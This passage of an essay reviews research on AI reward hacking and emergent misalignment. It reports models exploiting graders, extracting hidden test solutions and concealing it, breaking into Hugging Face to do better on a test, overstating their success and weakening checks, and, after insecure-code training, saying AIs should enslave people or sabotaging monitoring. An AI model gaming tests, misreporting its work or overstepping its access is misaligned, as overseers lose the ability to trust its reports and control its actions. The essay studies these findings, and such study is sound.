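Rogero also describes a study that more clearly separates understanding an instruction from acting on it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted, and about what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as its reinforcement learning progressed. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding,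 since the researchers had supplied the beliefs.

Understanding may be necessary for this kind of cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined whether models could tell if their own code was correct, predict whether the grader would accept it, and find a way to exploit the difference. In the setting it studied, cheating appeared only in models that showed a measurable grasp of these things. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback seemed to strengthen that grasp, while safety training partly kept models from acting on it. Knowing what a task is for can help a model do it properly or see where the grader can be fooled.

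More recent models have cheated so much that their abilities are hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this, and it had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested.

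METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, and that the model mostly cheated openly. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found the model was much less likely than its predecessor to say it was being tested. It may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed and not said so.

It is less clear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Rogero, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and so has a side in this dispute, describes the results as mixed. Two comparisons found that more capable models cheated more, except for one company's models in each, and a third found that they cheated less. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining cheating rates from different tests, because the tests differ in how easy cheating is and in what they count as cheating.

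Models' disobedience has clearly become more severe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on a test. Nobody could read their instructions as permitting this. The commenter who asked Yudkowsky when the trouble would start had imagined not seeing disobedience this blatant.

Cheating also happens in ordinary work. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding assistants and often found assistants overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the records, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. This kind of work is closer than a programming contest to the office example, where an assistant might report that the drive is ready for the audit when it has only renamed the folders.

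### How bad behaviour spreads

The main reason to believe premise 4 is that human-like structure should help a model apply a correction to similar cases. The same structure could also help bad lessons spread. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly hostile or harmful, including some that said AIs should enslave people.

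In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the model hardly changed in other conversations. The assistant was producing the same kind of code as in the main experiment, so the model's later behaviour depended on whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving someone or helping them.

One would expect this from a model that groups actions somewhat as people do. People see selling someone a faulty lock as more like other betrayals than like honest locksmithing. A model with similar categories could learn from the insecure code that it is the kind of assistant that harms people, whereas a model that grouped its examples only by programming language would probably have learned just to write bad code. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that pushing a word along one axis of meaning also moves it along related ones. This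 makes such spillover plausible, though their experiment examined ratings of words rather than a model's behavior.

Reward hacking can spread to other bad behaviour in the same way. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour became less common, presumably because cheating with permission isn't a betrayal. As with the security class, the meaning of the act seems to have mattered more than the act itself. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it.

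Changing a model's beliefs about cheating doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on artificial documents could keep reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, and found that it did not. The researchers also asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 (strong disapproval) to 100 (strong approval). The failure of the training makes it harder to explain the spread of misbehaviour simply by a model's stated views of right and wrong, and suggests that those views can be a poor guide to what the model has learned from its own behaviour.

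Ordinary safety training may hide the problem without removing it. In Anthropic's experiment, training on human feedback stopped the bad behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A manager who tested such an assistant by asking about invoices would get sensible, courteous answers, and might then give it access to the shared drive, where it could still behave badly.
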